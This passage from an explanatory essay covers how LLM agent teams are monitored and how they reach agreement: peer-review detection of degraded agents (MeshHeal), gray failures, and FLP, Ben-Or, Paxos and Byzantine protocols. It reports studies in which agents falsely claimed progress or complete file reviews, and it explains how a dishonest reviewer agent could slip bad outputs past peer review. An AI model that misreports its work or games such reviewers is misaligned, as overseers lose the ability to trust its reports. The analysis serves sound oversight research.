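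M can avoid some of these errors by measuring progress without relying on D's account. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent repeatedly revised its work while a simulation of users, hidden from the agent, measured the effect. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought no improvement or made things worse. A separate judge model that read the work, the changes and its own past verdicts did little better. Of the cycles it accepted, 44% had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where success could be verified from the work itself, the judge accepted no false progress. The study is a small pilot, but it suggests that M should count tests that newly pass on a clean copy of the repository, not steps or claims.

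### False reports and deception

A false report doesn't show that D is deceptive. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks and compared their final reports with the record of their tool calls. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it, yet in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the report claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

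Smyth and colleagues make no inference about intent, and M cannot infer it either. If D claims to have read the payment module and the tool log contains no such read, M can establish that the claim is false. But M cannot tell whether D lost track of its work or is hiding something, because the messages would be the same in both cases. M also cannot detect from the log that an agent plans to deceive if the agent has so far worked well and reported truthfully.

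### Gray failures

In a *gray failure*, an agent keeps giving answers in a valid format, but the quality of its work has dropped and stays low. The term comes from cloud computing, where parts of a system can degrade while failure detectors still report them as healthy. A single wrong answer isn't a gray failure, because healthy agents also make mistakes. Possible causes of gray failure include corrupted context, outdated memory, a broken tool and a change of model.

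Claude Code had such a failure in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the company's agent products and notes that the API, through which programs call the model directly, was unaffected. One change, described in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), was made on March 26 and should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive but would not have interrupted its heartbeats.

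*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents from eight weeks of running a personal-assistant system with 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. People reading the output caught about 70% of them, but Wu included only incidents that the automated checks had missed for a time, so this figure doesn't measure how well such checks work in general. In one incident, an error page ended up in a cache, and the model turned it into a plausible report about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

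Statistical monitors that use little compute can catch some of these failures. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) trains monitors only on healthy runs, using measurements such as the model's uncertainty about each token. The monitors detected corrupted content poorly, scoring 0.28 out of 1. Adding a check on the content itself raised the score to 0.59, but didn't help where the corruption left the text of the tool results unchanged.

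### Peer review in MeshHeal

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MeshHeal*, use the agents themselves to detect gray failures, without a central monitor. Each agent has certain abilities, and only a neighbour with the same abilities may review its work. If D were part of such a network, each of its outputs would go through these steps before anyone used it:

1. A neighbour in good standing scores the output three times on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system takes the median.
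2. If the median is 0.40 or lower, if the three scores disagree strongly, or if D is already on a watch list, a committee of two reviewers takes over. They score the output separately, read each other's reasons and score it again.
3. If the average of their final scores is 0.40 or lower, the reviewers write corrections, and the group uses a combined version in place of D's output. The low score still counts against D.

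The rule about disagreement probably matters little. It requires a standard deviation of at least 0.55, and the standard deviation of three scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed about 0.58. In practice, the rule adds only outputs that got two scores near 1 and one near 0.

To find a lasting decline, the system compares D's scores with those of its normal neighbours, meaning those neither isolated nor on the watch list. For each kind of work, it subtracts D's score from their recent average. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average of D's last eight shortfalls, $m$ the median shortfall among these neighbours, and $p_{25}$ their 25th percentile. D's suspicion level is

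$$z = \frac{\bar{x} - m}{\max(m - p_{25},\ 0.10)}.$$

At a level of 1.2, D goes on the watch list, and a committee reviews everything it produces. If its level is 2 or above for two updates in a row, D is isolated, so it gets no ordinary work but still relays messages. After ten tasks, D becomes eligible for a *recovery probe*, a real task whose result a committee reviews. If its level falls far enough, D returns to the watch list and later to normal work.

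Suppose the neighbours average 0.89, their median shortfall is zero, and they vary so little that the denominator is 0.10. If D averages 0.80, its level is 0.9 and the system does nothing. If D averages 0.75, its level is 1.4 and the system puts it on the watch list. The system isolates D only if its average falls 0.20 below the neighbours' average.

### What MeshHeal achieved

In the main experiment, six agents attempted 252 tasks from each of three benchmarks. Two of them then switched to a much weaker model, and the group attempted another 252 tasks from each. After the switch, accuracy was 0.839 with MeshHeal and 0.807 with Symphony, the strongest alternative, which runs three plans in parallel and lets the agents vote. MeshHeal used about 51,000 tokens per task and Symphony 115,000. RAPS, which routes work away from agents with a poor reputation, used 48,000, but its accuracy was 0.653.

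In another experiment, with 630 mathematics problems, the two agents failed and recovered at different times. MeshHeal isolated one after 8.0 tasks on average (between 2 and 16 over five runs) and the other after 12.4 (between 6 and 22). Until then, only the review of each output protected the group. Both agents stayed isolated until they recovered, but they did not return to normal work until about 45 tasks later. Over the 504 tasks after the first failure, accuracy was 0.812 with MeshHeal and 0.806 with Symphony. MeshHeal's advantage in accuracy thus nearly vanished, but it still used less than half as many tokens.

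Other tests used networks of 96, 288 and 576 agents in which a third of the agents were degraded. MeshHeal isolated every degraded agent, even when the largest network had fewer than 1% of the possible connections.

Comparing agents with their peers worked better than judging each by its own scores. The table combines tests with two pairs of strong and weak models. CUSUM is a standard statistical method that adds up deviations over time.

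| Detector | Degraded agents missed | Healthy agents isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score threshold | 0 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| CUSUM | 1 of 4 | 2 of 8 |
| Comparison with peers | 0 of 4 | 0 of 8 |

These are small numbers. If the eight healthy agents count as independent trials, zero false isolations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31% at 95% confidence.

### Limits of peer review

The simulated failures were easy to detect. The main experiment swapped a 120-billion-parameter model for a one-billion-parameter one, and in an audit, review scores averaged 0.89 for healthy agents and 0.08 for degraded ones. MeshHeal also caught both degraded agents in an additional test that used a milder swap, to a four-billion-parameter model. But a bug like the one in Claude Code leaves the same model in place, and the drop in scores could easily stay below 0.20.

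Reviewers may also share the fault. If A, B, C and D all ran the affected version of Claude Code, their scores might fall together, which would keep D's shortfall near zero, and their reviews might also get worse. Models can make the same errors even without a common bug. In the large networks, the researchers made sure that every agent doing ordinary work had at least one normal neighbour with the same ability.

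Separate evidence suggests that peer scores are informative. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), twelve models judged each other's answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, peer scores correlated with actual accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.54 for self-scores. But some judges were much harsher than others, so if D has only one possible reviewer and that reviewer is harsh, D could look degraded when it isn't.

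Peer review is probably harder when there is no short answer to check. MeshHeal's benchmarks consist of questions with known answers. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that act in simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. The best model judge could barely detect these false claims, scoring 0.54 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. The judges tended to treat longer and more complex sequences of actions as a sign of success.

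None of the agents in MeshHeal tried to deceive the others, and its committee rule offers little protection against an agent that does. If an honest reviewer scores a bad output 0 and a dishonest one scores it 1, the average is 0.5 and the output passes. If the first reviewer is dishonest, it can usually pass a bad output without any committee.

### Error rates instead of guarantees

Chandra and Toueg define completeness and accuracy for crashes, and a process has either crashed or it hasn't. For gray failures, M has to work with error rates. Completeness is then measured by the share of degraded agents that M detects within a given number of tasks, and accuracy by the rate at which M suspects healthy ones.

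In the MeshHeal audit, reviewers flagged 88% of the outputs from degraded agents and 4.4% of those from healthy agents. The audit labelled outputs by the agent's condition rather than by correctness, so some of the flagged outputs from healthy agents were probably real mistakes. If one output in fifty came from a degraded agent, only about 29% of flagged outputs would come from degraded agents. A single flag is therefore weak evidence, which is why the system averages over several tasks before it isolates an agent.

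Averaging makes false suspicions rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose that in every 100 tasks, a healthy D has a 1% chance of being isolated after a run of bad scores, independently of what happened before. D's chance of avoiding isolation for 10,000 tasks is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and it approaches zero as the work continues. The same is true of every other healthy agent, so M can't guarantee even eventual weak accuracy, which requires that after some time at least one correct process is never suspected. A consensus protocol that needs an Eventually Weak detector therefore can't use M's list of suspects.

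M could recover a weaker form of the guarantee by averaging scores over a slowly growing number of tasks. This would work if scores were independent, healthy scores always followed the same known distribution, and degraded scores were lower on average by at least a known amount. False suspicions would then stop with probability one, and M would still catch every lasting decline, though more and more slowly. The growing timeout for crashes similarly depends on delays eventually settling. For quality scores, the assumption of a stable distribution fails whenever an update changes the model or the team moves on to harder tasks.

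## Does the impossibility of guaranteed consensus apply to LLM agents?

Even without a dependable list of suspects, A, B, C and D could try to agree on a version of the database layer just by exchanging messages. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if delays are unbounded and one member may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that such a group ever decides. Computer scientists call the theorem FLP, after the initials of the three surnames. kirancodes argues that this limit applies to teams of coding agents however capable the models become.

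### What the theorem says

Each process starts with an input of 0 or 1, which could stand for the old and new versions of the database layer. It can make one decision, which it cannot change. The processes are deterministic, so a process's state and the message it receives determine what it does next. They have no synchronised clocks and no way to detect a crash.

The model's other assumptions make consensus easier. At most one process crashes, and the network delivers every message exactly once and uncorrupted, though perhaps late and out of order. A process can have infinitely many states and can send a message to all the others in a single step.

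The theorem states that no protocol can meet all of these conditions:

- No two processes decide differently.
- Both 0 and 1 are possible decisions, which excludes a protocol that always picks 0.
- In every run with at most one crash, some process eventually decides.

Real applications would want every surviving process to decide, which is harder still.

The impossibility result applies only if a process can crash while the protocol is running. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of the processes are alive at the start and none of them crashes later. Agreement can therefore still be guaranteed if D never starts, but not if D might stop halfway.

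### Why a group can stay undecided forever

The proof assumes that some protocol always decides and derives a contradiction. A state of the system is *bivalent* if both decisions are still possible from it.

Some starting state must be bivalent. Suppose the agents' initial preferences always fixed the outcome, with some sets of preferences leading to the old version and others to the new one. We could turn a set of the first kind into one of the second by changing one agent's preference at a time. At some step, the outcome would switch because of a single agent, say C. But if C crashes before it sends anything, A, B and D must still decide, and they can make the same decision in both cases because they never learn C's preference. This contradicts the assumption that the initial preferences fixed the outcome.

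From a bivalent state, a scheduler that controls all delays can also deliver any waiting message and still leave the outcome open. Suppose instead that delivering a certain message to D always settled the outcome, whatever happened beforehand. There would then be two states, one step apart, where delivering the message settles on the old version in the earlier state and the new version in the later one.

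If the step between them belongs to another agent, such as A, then A and D can act in either order with the same result. But then D could receive its message, which settles the outcome on the old version, and A's step would switch it to the new one. This is a contradiction, because a settled outcome can't change.

If the step belongs to D, suppose D pauses just before taking it. The others must eventually decide without D, since it may have crashed. If D was only slow, it can then resume and either receive the message at once, which settles the outcome on the old version, or take the other step first, which settles it on the new one. The others have already decided, so one of these outcomes contradicts their decision.

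The scheduler can therefore take the processes in turn, deliver each one's oldest message, and choose the events in between so that the state stays bivalent. Every process keeps running and receives every message sent to it, but none ever decides.

No process crashes in this endless run. It can happen because D might crash, so the others must be ready to decide without D. M therefore can't conclude that any agent is faulty just because the group never settles.

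*Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, explains that every protocol has some run in which the next message to a single server determines the decision. If that server fails right after receiving the message, the others can't find out which decision is still allowed. According to the notes, a protocol may well cope with many single failures, but not with every possible one.

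The theorem rules out a guarantee that the group will decide, but it allows safe protocols that nearly always reach a decision. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* points out that designers can make endless indecision arbitrarily unlikely. M can therefore check from a complete log that no two agents committed to different versions, but it can't guarantee that they will commit to one.

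### Flipping coins

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, responded to an early version of the theorem by letting processes make random choices. The protocol works for $n$ processes, of which up to $f$ may crash, as long as $n > 2f$. With four agents and one possible crash, each round goes as follows:

1. Every agent sends its current preference to all four, itself included, and waits until it has three preferences.
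2. If all three are the same, the agent sends everyone a proposal for that version. Otherwise, it sends a question mark. (In general, an agent waits for $n-f$ preferences and proposes a version if more than $n/2$ of them match.)
3. Every agent waits for three of these second messages. If at least two are proposals, it decides on the proposed version. If only one is, it adopts that version as its preference. If none is, it flips a coin to choose its new preference.
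4. The next round begins, and agents that have decided keep taking part.

Suppose A, B and C prefer the old version and D prefers the new one. A and B hear from A, B and C, so they propose the old version. C and D each hear from three agents, including D, so they send question marks. A then receives the second messages of A, B and C, counts two proposals and decides on the old version. D hears from A, C and D, counts one proposal and adopts the old version. Each agent misses at most one of the four messages, so nobody can miss both proposals. Every agent still running therefore starts the next round preferring the old version and decides on it.

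Two agents can't propose different versions in the same round, because each proposal needs three of the four preferences. The agents therefore never reach conflicting decisions, whatever the coins show, and they need the coins only to finish.

If the agents start split two against two, any three preferences are mixed, so nobody makes a proposal and all four flip coins. The coins all match with probability $2 \cdot (1/2)^4 = 1/8$. If only three match, a hostile scheduler can still prevent a decision by making sure everyone hears the dissenting preference, but it can't prevent one once all four match. After 50 rounds of flips, the chance that the group is still undecided is $(7/8)^{50}$, or about 0.1%. This chance keeps falling towards zero, so the group decides *with probability 1*, although no fixed number of rounds is guaranteed to be enough.

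Larger groups can take far longer to agree. If twenty agents must withstand nine crashes, the chance that all their coins match is one in 524,288. Ben-Or proved that the expected number of rounds stays constant if $f$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$, because chance alone then often produces a majority too large for the scheduler to hide.

Ordinary delays obstruct consensus much less than a hostile scheduler does. Brooker, in *Distributed Consensus*, simulated 100,000 runs with five processes and one possible crash, and many finished in the first round. Brooker also stresses that the definition of consensus doesn't require the majority to win, so if four processes start with 0 and one with 1, they may decide on 1. An agreement protocol therefore doesn't ensure that the agents pick the better version.

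Ben-Or's protocol is short, but proving it correct in general took decades. In *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, Aguilera and Toueg (2012) gave what they believe is the first full proof for every $f < n/2$ against a scheduler that can see all states and messages.

### Waiting for delays to settle

Dwork and colleagues kept the processes deterministic and assumed partial synchrony instead. Their protocol for crashes needs $n \geq 2f + 1$, and the agents take turns leading. If A leads, a turn works roughly like this for four agents and one possible crash:

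1. Every agent tells A which versions it could accept. An agent that has locked a version accepts no other.
2. If at least three agents could accept some version, A asks everyone to lock it.
3. The agents that receive this request lock the version and tell A. Once two have done so, A decides on it.
4. The agents tell each other about their locks. An agent drops its lock if it hears of a lock on a different version from the same turn or a later one.

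Once A has decided, at least two agents hold locks on its version, so no other version can get the three acceptances it needs. Lost or late messages can make a turn fail, but they can't cause a conflicting decision. Once message delays settle, every correct agent decides within $4(n+1)$ message rounds, which is 20 for four agents.

Failure detectors offer another way round the theorem, as long as timing or outside information makes them accurate enough.

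### Are coding agents solving consensus?

kirancodes begins with the ambiguity of prompts. Let $\Phi(P)$ be the set of programs that would satisfy a prompt $P$. Each agent $i$ writes a component $\phi_i$, and the components fit together only if they all refine one and the same program:

$$\exists \phi \in \Phi(P)\ \ \forall i:\ \phi_i \text{ refines } \phi.$$

For example, if the agent writing the network code picks a library that uses callbacks, the agent integrating the components has to design around callbacks. kirancodes concludes that the agents face a consensus problem. Since messages can wait indefinitely and agents can crash, FLP would apply, and waiting for smarter models would not help.

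If the proof's premises hold, smarter models still can't guarantee consensus, because the proof sets no limit on what a process can work out between messages. It would also apply to a team of human programmers who followed a deterministic protocol.

But a shared prompt doesn't by itself create a consensus problem. Agents that receive the same prompt can all follow a fixed rule, such as always using callbacks, and their components will fit together without any messages. The theorem doesn't apply to a fixed rule like this because it requires that both decisions be possible. Agents need consensus when a choice has to depend on something only some of them know, such as a serious bug A has found in the callback library. This happens often in software development, but it concerns particular decisions rather than the whole project.

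Decisions in the theorem are also final, whereas agents can revise their code, which makes agreement easier. Suppose the versions are numbered, and each agent announces its preferred version, forwards every announcement it receives, and always uses the lowest-numbered version it has heard of. Once all announcements have arrived, all surviving agents use the same version, and this requires no assumption about timing. But if D's announcement is missing, A can't tell whether it will still arrive and change the choice, so A doesn't know when it can safely commit to a version, for example by publishing a release.

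*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* centres on the similar question of how a group can tell that its agreement is stable enough to commit. In the paper's example, an agent notices an error in its own answer after reading the others' reasoning, and the majority shifts. Inputs in the classical model never change in this way.

kirancodes also reports that agents often go back and forth, with one picking a design and another reverting it. This looks like the endless run in the proof, but a simple rule like the one about the lowest number would stop it. The theorem isn't needed to explain it.

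### Are delays unbounded and models deterministic?

Agents can crash. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a project with sixteen agents, one of which accidentally killed the program that was running it.

Agents' delays also have no guaranteed bound unless the host imposes one. But the endless run also requires those delays to keep falling in exactly the wrong order, and we have no reason to expect model providers or test suites to produce such an order. Aspnes (2002) showed that random timing can be enough to reach consensus. In one protocol for processes with shared memory, independent random delays let some process pull ahead quickly, so the time needed grows at most logarithmically with the number of active processes. Agents that use the same provider won't have fully independent delays, but their delays are probably closer to this case than to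 the delays a hostile scheduler would choose.

The theorem also assumes that timeouts are unavailable, but the hosts of real agents can use them, so partial synchrony usually describes such systems better. The host should enforce the timeouts, because Carlini found that Claude couldn't tell time and would spend hours running tests if left alone.

Of FLP's assumptions, determinism fits LLM agents worst. Most agents sample their outputs at random. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still don't give reproducible answers. According to a passage quoted by Willison, this is mainly because the number of requests a server processes together varies with its load. Strictly speaking, FLP therefore doesn't apply to most LLM agents. They may still fail to agree, because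 randomness helps only as part of a suitable protocol, such as Ben-Or's.

kirancodes states the theorem as ruling out consensus "in bounded time", and lecture slides from the University of Washington use the same phrase. The theorem is stronger than this. When delays are unbounded, even agents that never crash can't promise a decision in bounded time, because any message may take longer than the bound. They can, however, wait for all four preferences and apply a fixed rule, and they will always decide eventually. FLP shows that a single possible crash removes even this weaker promise. The difference matters for Ben-Or's protocol, which has no time bound either but still decides with probability 1.

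The post also counts software as safe only if it meets the user's specification. FLP is about whether decisions match, so it doesn't cover software quality.

### Do models supply independent coins?

Ben-Or's protocol assumes that each agent flips a fair coin, independently of the other agents and of its own earlier flips. A language model asked to pick 0 or 1 may not meet this assumption, but some violations do less harm than others.

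A shared bias makes agents more likely to agree. If four agents each independently pick 0 with probability 0.9, all four choices match about 66% of the time, compared with 12.5% for fair coins. Opposite biases make agreement less likely. If A and B pick 0 with probability 0.9 while C and D pick 1 with probability 0.9, all four match only 1.6% of the time. Opposite biases could arise if each agent's context contains its own earlier arguments for one version and the model tends to stick with what it has defended.

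Operators sometimes fix the random seed to reproduce a run. If the rest of the computation is reproducible too, the agent's output depends only on its context, so the agent is deterministic and FLP applies again. Delays would still have to line up with the seed to keep the group undecided forever, which is unlikely by accident. A more practical danger is a host that resets the seed every round. If A then always draws 0 and C always draws 1, their coins will never match.

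Agents with the same seed and context would all draw the same value, in effect sharing one coin. A shared coin usually speeds up agreement, but Aguilera and Toueg showed that it can sometimes prevent Ben-Or's protocol from finishing.

Variation caused by server load isn't a safe substitute for a coin, because nothing makes it fair or independent across agents. It is simpler for each agent's host to run the protocol and draw the coins from the operating system's random number generator. The model then only has to supply the initial preference. If the coins are still biased or correlated, the group may take longer to decide, but it won't make conflicting decisions.

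### Can one supervisor solve the problem?

A team can avoid consensus by letting one supervisor make every choice. kirancodes objects that when the supervisor merges one design, agents that built on another may have to redo their work. This is a real problem, but a single decider still needs no consensus protocol. In *Paxos Made Simple*, Lamport (2001) writes that the easiest way to choose a value is to have a single decider accept the first proposal it receives. If that decider fails, though, the group can't make further progress.

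Claude Code's agent teams have this weakness. According to Anthropic, the main session remains the lead for its lifetime and can't hand over leadership. Resuming a session also doesn't restore teammates that ran inside it. This design is probably sensible for four agents on one laptop, since they would all stop anyway if the laptop crashed, and a person can restart the team. It is less suitable for agents on several machines that have to keep working unattended.

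Adding a backup supervisor brings the problem back. Suppose the lead, L, goes silent and the backup, B, takes over after ten minutes. If L was only slow, the team now has two leads who may choose different versions. The University of Washington slides describe a separate server that determines who is in charge. But that server can fail too, and its backup would have to judge whether the server has failed or is just slow.

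Lamport's Paxos protocol makes such takeovers safe by requiring a majority to accept each choice. Suppose L proposed the old version as proposal 1 before it went silent, and B wants to make proposal 2. B first asks three of the four agents to promise that they will accept no proposal numbered below 2, and to report the latest proposal they have accepted. If three agents had already accepted L's proposal, at least two of them must be among those B asks, so B learns of the old version and must propose it again. If fewer than three had accepted it, the promises stop it from reaching three later.

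Two leads can therefore be active at once without the team choosing two versions. But they can keep interrupting each other with ever higher proposal numbers, so the team needs to settle on one lead to guarantee progress. Lamport notes that, because of FLP, a reliable election must use either randomness or real time, such as timeouts. A failed election delays the team but doesn't cause it to choose two versions.

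A shared repository can also act as the decider. Carlini's sixteen agents had no supervisor and claimed tasks by writing lock files to a git repository. If two agents tried to claim the same task, git forced the second to pick another. *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, a survey, lists stronger synchronisation mechanisms as a way around FLP, along with randomness, timing assumptions and failure detectors. But the agents still depend on the repository. If an agent dies while holding a lock, its lock file remains, and whoever deletes the file must first judge whether the agent is dead or slow.

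The locks also didn't stop the agents from duplicating work inside a large task. When they began compiling the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test program rather than an agreement protocol. The program compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the agents' own compiler. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files.

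Even a supervisor that never fails can't tell whether D is slow or has stopped. It can choose a database version without hearing from D, but it can't deliver a release without the payment code. If it reassigns the payment code from D to C, and D later returns with finished work, the supervisor has to discard one of the two implementations.

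## How many lying agents can a group withstand?

The agreement protocols in the last section tolerate agents that stop or are slow, but not agents that send false messages. Suppose A, B and D vote on which version of the database layer to use. A prefers the old version and B the new one. D tells A that it prefers the old version and tells B that it prefers the new one. A and B both count the votes they received correctly, but A finds a two-to-one majority for the old version and B finds one for the new version, so they start building incompatible code.

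Computer scientists call D's behaviour *equivocation*, which means sending conflicting statements to different receivers. An LLM agent can equivocate without any plan to deceive. If A and B separately ask D which version it prefers, D's model generates a new answer each time, from a context that may have changed in between.

### The Byzantine generals

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed how many lying processes a group can withstand. Lamport later recalled that, until then, people had generally assumed a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty one. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story because Lamport thought a story would attract more attention.

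In the story, a commanding general sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. A solution must meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

A solution also lets a group vote. Each agent takes one turn as commander and sends out its own vote. All correct agents then hold the same list of votes, even if some entries come from liars, and they can all apply the same rule to it, such as taking the majority.

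The basic version of the problem assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. Detecting a missing message requires a known limit on delays, so the system is synchronous.

### Why three agents can't withstand one liar

Suppose agent A tells agents B and C which database version to use, and B and C then tell each other what they heard. One of the three may be lying, and their messages are unsigned.

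| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty agent | C | A | B |
| A tells B | old | old | new |
| A tells C | old | new | new |
| C tells B that A said | new | new | new |
| B tells C that A said | old | old | old |

B receives the same messages in runs 1 and 2. In run 1, A is correct, so B must use the old version, and it does the same in run 2. C receives the same messages in runs 2 and 3. In run 3, A is correct and C must use the new version, so C also uses it in run 2. In run 2, B and C are both correct but use different versions.

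Further discussion between B and C doesn't help, because the liar can keep its story consistent. Pease and colleagues proved that the problem is unsolvable even with infinitely many rounds of messages. Lamport and colleagues give an informal argument much like the one above, but warn against trusting such reasoning because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results.

The result extends to larger groups. If six agents could withstand two liars, three agents could each simulate two of the six and so withstand one liar, which is impossible. In general, a group without signatures needs at least $3f+1$ members to withstand $f$ liars. Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement requires just as many, even if the loyal generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other.

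A group of four agents can withstand one liar. Agent A sends its choice to B, C and D. Each of them tells the other two what it received, then takes the majority of its three reports. If D is the liar, B and C each still have two true reports of A's choice. If A is the liar, B, C and D all hold the same three reports, so they reach the same result. Withstanding $f$ liars takes $f+1$ rounds of messages, including the round in which A sends its choice.

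### Signatures help if delays have a known limit

The three-agent argument works only if C can misreport what A said. Suppose each agent signs its messages and nobody can forge another's signature. In run 1, C can't show B a message signed by A for the new version, so B uses the old one. In run 2, B and C forward A's signed messages to each other. Both then hold two conflicting statements that only A could have signed, and both fall back on the same default.

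If messages are signed and their delays have a known limit, the honest agents will all obey the same order no matter how many others lie. A vote among the agents still needs enough honest voters to produce a sensible result, but the honest agents will all count the same votes.

But B must also know when to stop waiting. If it acts on A's first message before C's copy of the second arrives, it will choose the old version before learning that A equivocated. Even Lamport and colleagues' signed protocol therefore needs timeouts, which rely on a known maximum message delay and closely synchronised clocks.

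### The limit when delays are unbounded

In an asynchronous system, an agent can wait for only $n-f$ replies, counting its own, because the other $f$ agents may have crashed and may never reply. But the missing agents may instead be honest and slow, in which case all $f$ liars could be among those that did reply.

Suppose two correct agents each act on $n-f$ replies. The two sets of repliers, or quorums, share at least

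$$2(n-f) - n = n-2f$$

members. If all of these shared members are liars, they can support one version to the first agent and another version to the second. To rule this out, the overlap must contain more than $f$ agents, so that at least one is honest:

$$n-2f \geq f+1, \quad\text{or}\quad n \geq 3f+1.$$

With three agents and one liar, the quorums can be {A, D} and {B, D}, which share only D, and D could be the liar. With four agents and one liar, each quorum has three members, so any two quorums share at least two agents, at least one of them honest. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) derives the same inequality, $n > 3f$ for $n$ agents and $f$ liars, by requiring that honest replies outnumber false ones among the $n-f$ replies received.

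Signatures don't lower this limit, as an argument adapted from Bracha and Toueg, in *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols*, shows. Take three agents, with D as the sender:

1. D is correct and sends "old". B has crashed. A must accept "old" without ever hearing from B.
2. D is correct and sends "new". A has crashed. B must accept "new" without ever hearing from A.
3. D is faulty. It treats A as in the first case and B as in the second, and the messages between A and B are slow. A accepts "old" and B accepts "new".

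D signs only its own statements, so it forges nothing. Once the slow messages arrive, A and B can see that D signed both versions, but by then they have already acted. Dwork and colleagues found the same for partial synchrony. The table gives the smallest group that can withstand $f$ faults, according to their results and the earlier ones they cite.

| Worst kind of fault | Known limits on delay | Limits unknown, or valid only eventually |
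|---|---|---|
| Crash | no minimum beyond $f$ | $2f+1$ |
| Byzantine, with signatures | no minimum beyond $f$ | $3f+1$ |
| Byzantine, without signatures | $3f+1$ | $3f+1$ |

The limit is $n \geq 3f+1$, or equivalently $n > 3f$, so a group needs at least four agents to withstand one liar. Informal accounts sometimes misstate it as $n > 3f+1$, which would require five. Odoh (2025) makes a more serious error in *Distributed Computing from First Principles* by describing a quorum as at least a third of the live processes. Two groups of that size may have no members in common, so they could make conflicting decisions.

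A team needs three more agents to withstand each additional liar. Teams of four, five or six agents can withstand only one liar, and a team needs seven to withstand two.

### Bracha's reliable broadcast

Gabriel Bracha devised a protocol that prevents equivocation from splitting a group, even when delays are unbounded. Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020) gives a short modern version. It needs no signatures, as long as each receiver can tell who sent a message. With four agents and at most one liar, it works as follows:

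1. The sender sends its statement to all four agents, itself included.
2. The first time an agent receives a statement from the sender, it sends everyone an "echo" of it. It never echoes a second one.
3. An agent that has received matching echoes from three agents sends everyone a "ready" message for that statement. It also does so after receiving matching "ready" messages from two agents.
4. An agent that has received matching "ready" messages from three agents accepts the statement.

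For larger groups, the thresholds are $n-f$ echoes, $f+1$ "ready" messages to join in, and $n-f$ "ready" messages to accept.

If A is the sender and D is the liar, A, B and C all echo A's statement. Each of them receives three matching echoes, sends "ready" and then receives three matching "ready" messages. D can send a false echo and a false "ready" message, but one of each is too few to trigger anything.

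Now suppose D is the sender and equivocates. It sends "old" to A and B and "new" to C, and it also sends them different echoes.

| Agent | Echoes for "old" come from | Echoes for "new" come from | Sends "ready" for "old" because of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, D | C | three echoes |
| B | A, B, D | C | three echoes |
| C | A, B | C, D | "ready" messages from A and B |

C has received "new" from D and echoed it, but it still joins the other two correct agents in sending "ready" for "old". All three then have three "ready" messages for "old" and accept it. No correct agent can accept "new", because only C and D echo it.

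D could also echo "old" to A alone. A would then send "ready", but B and C would each have only two echoes for "old" and one "ready" message. Unless D helps further, nobody ever accepts anything. If agents accepted a statement straight after three echoes, A would have accepted "old" while B and C waited forever. The "ready" step prevents this. When an agent has three "ready" messages, at least two come from correct agents, which send theirs to everybody, and two are enough to make every other correct agent send "ready" too.

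Two correct agents can't accept different statements either. Each statement would need three echoes, so at least two agents would have echoed both. At least one of those two would be correct, but a correct agent echoes only once.

So either every correct agent accepts the same statement from a faulty sender, or none of them accepts anything. The protocol doesn't contradict FLP, since it doesn't guarantee that a faulty sender's broadcast will complete. If a broadcast from D never completes, M can't conclude that D is lying, because some messages may be late.

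A broadcast among four agents takes 36 messages, counting those that agents send to themselves. Sending them takes little compute compared with a single model call, but the number of messages grows with the square of the group's size. A broadcast among 576 agents, as in the largest MeshHeal network, would take about 660,000. Some such growth is unavoidable for agreement in general. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) proved in *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* that, in the worst case, every deterministic protocol for a non-trivial agreement problem needs a number of messages that grows at least with the square of the number of faults it must withstand.

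### Reaching a decision with a shared coin

Reliable broadcast lets the honest agents agree on what one agent said. To choose a database version, the group must also combine several agents' preferences, and FLP still rules out a deterministic protocol that always finishes. Ben-Or's protocol avoids this limit by using coin flips, but its version for lying processes needs $n > 5f$, or at least six agents to withstand one liar. According to Decentralized Thoughts, Bracha used reliable broadcast to reduce this requirement to $n > 3f$.

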